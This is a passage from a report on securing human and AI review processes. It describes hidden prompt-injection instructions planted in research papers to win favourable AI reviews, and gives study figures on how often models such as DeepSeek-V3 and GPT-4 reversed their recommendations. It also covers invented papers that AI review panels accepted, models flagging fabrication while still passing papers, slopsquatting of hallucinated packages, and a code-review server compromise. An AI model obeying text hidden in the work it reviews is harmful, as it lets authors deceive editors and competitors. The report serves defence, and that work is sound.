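If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent, but because of chance the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 per cent. With 70 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. The catch rate also gives a rough count of real errors. If the same reviewer found 21 real errors, there were probably about 30 in total (21 / 0.7), and the reviewer missed about nine. This holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so past mistakes that the organisation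 has already corrected make good test material.

Airports have long done something similar. Their X-ray machines add images of guns or explosives to the scans of some passengers' bags, and screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, investigated whether such tests also make people better at the real task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays and told them afterwards whether each had contained a T. In a later experiment with two different targets, people improved mainly at finding the one the researchers had planted more often. A newsroom that plants only wrong numbers may therefore make its editors better at spotting those but no better at spotting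 false quotations.

More vigilance can also mean more false alarms. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. Throughout the work, they also got feedback on test images with known answers. When half of the test images showed a cancerous cell, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but wrongly flagged more healthy ones.

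The kind of feedback matters too. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because they were told so often that nothing was there that they came to expect nothing. It may be better to give reviewers feedback on the planted errors than to tell them they were right about each clean report.

Planted errors can also give reviewers more reason to check. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. If one item in 50 contains a planted error, a careful reviewer earns the same expected bonus whether the AI is wrong once in ten items or once in 1,000. The bonus works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting known cases, a similar technique, did not improve detection over having two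 people examine each scan.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

When two people check the same work separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose Anna finds 20 errors in a report, Ben finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Ben found 10 of Anna's 20, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. If his 15 are half, the report contains about 30:

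20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. With numbers this small, the true figure could easily be between zero and about ten.

The calculation assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error because Anna found it. Suppose instead that both paste the report into the same language model and mostly copy its list. Anna again has 20 errors and Ben 15, but now they share 14. The estimated total becomes 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. They found 21 different errors between them, so they seem to have missed almost none. If the report contains 30 errors, they have missed nine, and they look more reliable than before because they tend to find and miss the same errors.

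People can share blind spots even when no AI model is involved. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell. Individuals missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells, and majority votes by groups of seven missed even more. Obvious errors cause a milder version of the same problem, because every reviewer finds them and their findings overlap more.

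Splitting the work distorts the estimate in the other direction. If Anna checks mainly the figures and Ben mainly the legal claims, they might share only two findings, and the formula would give an estimate of 150 errors. The method works best when both reviewers cover everything, don't share notes until they finish, and don't use the same model. Planting a few errors provides a further check. If Anna and Ben both miss the same six out of ten planted errors, a large overlap in their real findings doesn't show that they have caught most of the real errors.

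### Signs that a check has become nominal

Testing takes effort, so a manager may first look for warning signs in the approval records. Each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval took less time than reading would | The reviewer read an earlier draft, or a copy outside the approval system | Ask which version they read and what has changed since |
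| No rejections | Authors fix problems early, or the reviewer sends work back informally | Compare first drafts with approved versions |
| No comments | The work was sound, or they discussed it in person | Have someone else review a random sample |
| Little typing or clicking | The reviewer was reading and thinking | Ask about a difficult passage |

Managers who monitor on-screen activity could easily misread the last of these signs. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers were not typing for 62 per cent of the time on tasks where they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. Software that rewards constant activity would have favoured the less careful work. Silent approvals, which roughly doubled per reviewer at the company that set out to double its output, are similarly ambiguous.

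An estimate of how many errors to expect helps a manager interpret a record with no rejections. Suppose 5 per cent of reports deserve rejection and a careful reviewer catches half of those. Over 400 reports, that reviewer should reject about ten, and the chance of rejecting none is about 1 in 25,000 (0.975⁴⁰⁰). If only one report in 1,000 deserves rejection, the same reviewer has an 82 per cent chance of rejecting none. The manager can then learn almost nothing about the reviewer from the empty record, and will have to plant some errors to test whether the reviewer catches them.

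## Protecting checks against manipulation and system faults

Planted errors show how well a reviewer catches honest mistakes, but not what happens when an author deliberately tries to get past the check or when the checking program fails unnoticed. Both risks grow when a model replaces the human reviewer.

### How a model can take orders from the work it reads

An editor gives a human reviewer instructions separately from the manuscript. If the manuscript contained a request for a favourable report, the reviewer would know that it came from the author and would probably tell the editor. A language model receives the editor's instructions and the manuscript as one text. Its developers have trained it to follow instructions, and it has to infer from context which sentences are instructions and which are part of the manuscript. If it mistakes a sentence in the manuscript for an instruction,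 the author can control the review.

Putting an instruction to a model in a paper is what security researchers call prompt injection. The author can hide the instruction so that only the model reads it, and then even a reviewer who looks through the paper before uploading it will notice nothing. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) points out that an author who wins over one human reviewer still has to convince the others. A trick that works on a model, however, can work on every reviewer who uses that model.

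### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries and mostly worked in computer science, according to the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*. *Nature* confirmed at least 18 such papers. The idea seems to have spread from a November 2024 social-media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested it as protection against harsh AI reviews.

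The real number of cases is probably higher. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains that people could find these cases because arXiv keeps every version of a paper, and the authors had apparently forgotten to remove the hidden text before uploading. An author who hid the text only in the copy sent to the conference would not have been found this way.

ICML ruled that hiding an instruction in a paper to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though it had banned its reviewers from using language models that year. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), compares this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers are not allowed to accept bribes. The statement exempts hidden text that organisers use to detect AI-written reviews.

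One author, whose paper a conference rejected for containing a hidden request for praise, defended the tactic to the Blog of the APA by comparing it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. But the sauce affects only the thief, whereas the hidden request gives its author an advantage over others competing for a place. The author did have a grievance, because an earlier paper had been rejected with what looked like a purely AI-written review, and the editors had not found another reviewer. Telling the model to refuse the review would have addressed that problem without giving the author an advantage, and the author said that in hindsight they would do this instead.

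The practice of hiding instructions for AI reviewers in papers has since reached journals. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a hidden instruction in a preprint with an ordinary text search. The journal version no longer contained it. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted another journal article after its authors confirmed that they had inserted instructions for an AI reviewer.

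### How often the instructions work

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 180 medical manuscripts in the summer of 2025. The models first reviewed the unaltered manuscripts and recommended accepting or rejecting each one. The researchers then hid an instruction in each manuscript to recommend the opposite and asked again. In a third round, they kept the hidden text but told the models to ignore and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

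| Model | Reversed its recommendation | Reversed it despite the warning | Reported the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, the models reversed 84.4 per cent of their recommendations without the warning and 76.8 per cent with it. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that the warning didn't meaningfully help. However, the models had first recommended acceptance in 643 of the 720 reviews, so most of the hidden instructions asked for a rejection, which no author would request for their own paper. In the other 77 reviews, the hidden text asked for acceptance and succeeded 58 times without the warning (75 per cent) and 31 times with it (40 per cent). So the warning helped in the situation that editors should worry about most,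 though a dishonest author would still have had a good chance of success.

The researchers didn't have the models review the unaltered manuscripts twice, so some reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Such variation can't explain much of the result for DeepSeek-V3, which at first accepted 98 per cent of the manuscripts and then reversed every recommendation. Even when it reported the hidden text, it nearly always followed its instructions. An editor who reads only the recommendation would therefore miss the warning in the same review.

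Hidden text in a manuscript can distort both the verdict of an AI review and its list of criticisms, so an editor who uses only the list is still exposed. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested three small, older models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) on versions of one urology paper, some with planted flaws. The hidden text raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance from zero to nearly 100 per cent, and cut the share that found all the planted flaws from 18.9 to 8.5 per cent. With the hidden text in place, two of the three models recommended acceptance every time even when told to be strict.

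Newer models are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. The instructions raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to scores that would normally mean acceptance, though some model families resisted much better than others. These studies did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6-Sol, which other researchers were using to review papers by the autumn of 2026. Those models may resist better, but a journal would have to test that before relying on them.

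### Papers that deceive an AI reviewer without hidden text

In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers about experiments that had never taken place, and a panel of three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The researchers used 200 real ICLR submissions to set a pass mark at which the panel would accept about 32 per cent, the conference's own acceptance rate. At that mark, the invented papers did at least as well as real submissions, with acceptance rates between 32 and 67 per cent depending on how they presented their results. At a slightly lower pass mark, the highest rate was 82 per cent.

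The study did not compare the models with human reviewers, who might also have accepted many of these papers. Peer reviewers seldom see the raw data and usually trust that the experiments took place. But a person who suspects fraud is unlikely to recommend acceptance, whereas the models often recommended accepting papers they had flagged. For example, o3 gave a passing score to between 26 and 52 per cent of the papers it flagged for integrity concerns.

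Asking the models to look for fabrication made this contradiction worse. Among 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that drew a warning from at least one model rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share accepted also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. When o3 was asked only whether a paper contained fabricated material, it flagged 98 per cent of the invented papers but also 84 per cent of the real ones.

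An honest author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. Baumann and colleagues took 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, gave a model each paper with an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper. Nobody ran a new experiment or checked the result. The reviewing models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored the papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Most of the changes were to style, and many of the more substantial ones added interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

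Some of the increase may reflect clearer writing, which reviewers ought to reward. A rise of less than half a point could change the outcome only for papers near the acceptance threshold. Rules against hidden instructions would not prevent such rewriting, because conferences allow authors to edit with AI. King and Worthington propose that authors submit an AI review generated from the journal's official prompt. This would make such rewriting easy, because an author could keep revising the paper until the review was favourable. Their suggestion that editors use private prompts would help only if a paper tuned to one prompt did worse on another, and in Baumann and colleagues' test the rewrites raised scores from all three reviewing models.

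### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers have a problem similar to fabricated references. Most software depends on packages, ready-made pieces of code that a developer installs by name from a public registry. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. Usually the installation fails and the developer notices. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish harmful code under one of them. The next developer who tries to install that package then gets the harmful code instead of an error.

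*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested 16 models by having them write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, the share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for openly available ones. In total, the models invented more than 205,000 different names. The researchers then took a sample of the prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43 per cent of cases, the same name came back every time. This repetition helps attackers, who can ask a model ordinary programming questions to find invented names that other people are likely to get.

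These models are now old, and a coding agent that looks up each package before using it should make fewer such mistakes. Lookups work for academic references because an invented paper normally stays missing from the databases, but once an attacker has registered an invented package, the lookup finds it and the check passes.

A team therefore has to check who published a package and how long it has existed, as well as whether it exists. One safe arrangement is to let agents install only packages from an approved list and have a person examine each addition. Under the risk rule for code review described earlier, adding a package would count as high-risk even though it may change only one line. This arrangement slows development, and it doesn't help if an attacker takes over a package already on the list.

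### A code reviewer as a way in

An automated reviewer can also endanger the projects it is supposed to protect. CodeRabbit sells a service that reads pull requests and comments on them. In August 2025, Kudelski Security reported that its researchers had taken control of one of CodeRabbit's servers earlier that year by submitting a pull request for review. The server held credentials that would have let them read and change about a million code repositories, including private ones.

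CodeRabbit switched off the vulnerable component within hours of the researchers' report, replaced its credentials and moved the component into an isolated environment. It said that no customer data had been accessed. The fault lay in running a conventional code-checking program on a stranger's files without isolating it properly, not in the language model. But any reviewer that opens strangers' work faces this risk, and the possible damage was so large because a service that mainly wrote comments also held credentials for its customers' code.

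### Faults that need no attacker

A check fails open if it lets work through when it has stopped working. GitHub's documentation says that if a condition causes a job to be skipped, GitHub reports the job as successful, and the pull request can merge even if that job is required. A mistake in the condition could therefore switch off an AI reviewer for weeks while every change still appeared to have passed.

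Suppose a team receives 300 pull requests a week and its AI reviewer times out on the longest 5 per cent. If the team's software treats a missing answer as "no problems found", the 15 changes most likely to need a review pass without one each week. A milder version of this probably happened at ICLR, in the review that treated a paper's figures as empty space. The model still produced a fluent review, so the human reviewer saw no error message indicating that part of the paper was missing.

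A supplier can also change the checker's standard by releasing a new version, as Guo's comparison showed, but the customer can at least see that the version has changed. In September 2025, however, Anthropic reported that three technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks, although the model names had not changed. Its own tests had not detected the decline that users were complaining about.

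An organisation can detect such a change by running the checker every week on a set of past items with known faults. A single changed score proves little, because even the steadiest model that Voss describes sometimes gave the same paper different scores on different runs. The organisation first needs to measure how much the results vary between two runs on the same day. It can then look for a larger shift, especially one in which most scores move in the same direction or the checker stops finding a particular kind of fault.

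An outage is easier to notice but can stop every check at once. Using two suppliers helps less than it seems if both depend on the same third company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users.

If two AI reviewers are each out of service 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If they also share a network provider that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, they will be down together for nearly ten hours a year. An organisation can reduce this risk by asking each supplier which other companies its service depends on, though a supplier may not know every company that its own suppliers use.

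### Limiting the damage

The most direct defence against hidden instructions is to separate them from the work before the model reads it. A program can compare the text in a file with the text a person sees on the page, and hold back the file if they differ. But some differences are innocent, such as picture descriptions for blind readers, and organisers may have planted the text themselves to catch AI-written reviews, so a person has to look at the flagged passage before accusing anyone. The comparison also can't detect invented experiments or flattering rewrites, because those appear in the visible text.

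Some attempts to deceive the checking model will succeed, so it should have as little power as possible. It can return comments and a score, but it shouldn't be able to merge code, publish an article or use the credentials of someone who can. If an author deceives it, the review will be wrong, but a person still has to approve the release. This protection disappears if that person just accepts the model's recommendation, as tired approvers tend to do.

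According to Baumann and colleagues, the language-technology conference EMNLP shows AI reviews only to authors in its 2026 trial, after they have replied to the human reviewers, and doesn't use the AI reviews in its decisions. Authors therefore gain nothing by manipulating them. But this arrangement doesn't save any reviewing time, so it suits a trial better than an organisation that is short of reviewers.

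Jiang and colleagues recommend that a venue accept a paper with an integrity warning only if a senior reviewer overrides the warning. This would prevent a model from flagging a paper and still passing it. It would also create a lot of work with the models they tested. When o3 looked for fabrication while reviewing, it wrongly flagged 45 per cent of the real papers. At that rate, a conference with 10,000 honest submissions would have to review about 4,500 false warnings. The rule is more practical for warnings that a person can check quickly, such as one about a hidden passage in the file.

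Baumann and colleagues want venues to attack their own AI reviewers before using them, and to publish the prompts and model versions. Publishing these details lets outsiders look for biases and repeat the tests, but it also lets authors practise on the same reviewer before they submit. A venue could publish the details after it has made its decisions, which would allow an audit without helping that year's authors. The next year's authors could still use the details unless the venue changed the prompt.

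When a check is down, work that depends on it should stop. The software needs a separate "not checked" result that blocks the change, so that nobody can mistake a missing result for approval. A team can test this on a quiet day by switching the checker off and submitting a harmless change. If the change goes through, the check "fails open", meaning that the software lets work through unchecked. Blocking changes during an outage could delay an urgent security repair, so someone with the authority to release unchecked work under their own name should be on call, and should arrange a review afterwards.

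That person needs colleagues who can still do the review. A conference that has dismissed its volunteers can't recruit thousands of them in the week its AI service fails, and editors who haven't checked a story for a year will be slow and out of practice. An organisation can keep human review working by giving reviewers part of the ordinary work every week, without showing them what the model found. Comparing their results with the model's may also reveal a hidden instruction or a changed standard that the model's output alone would not.
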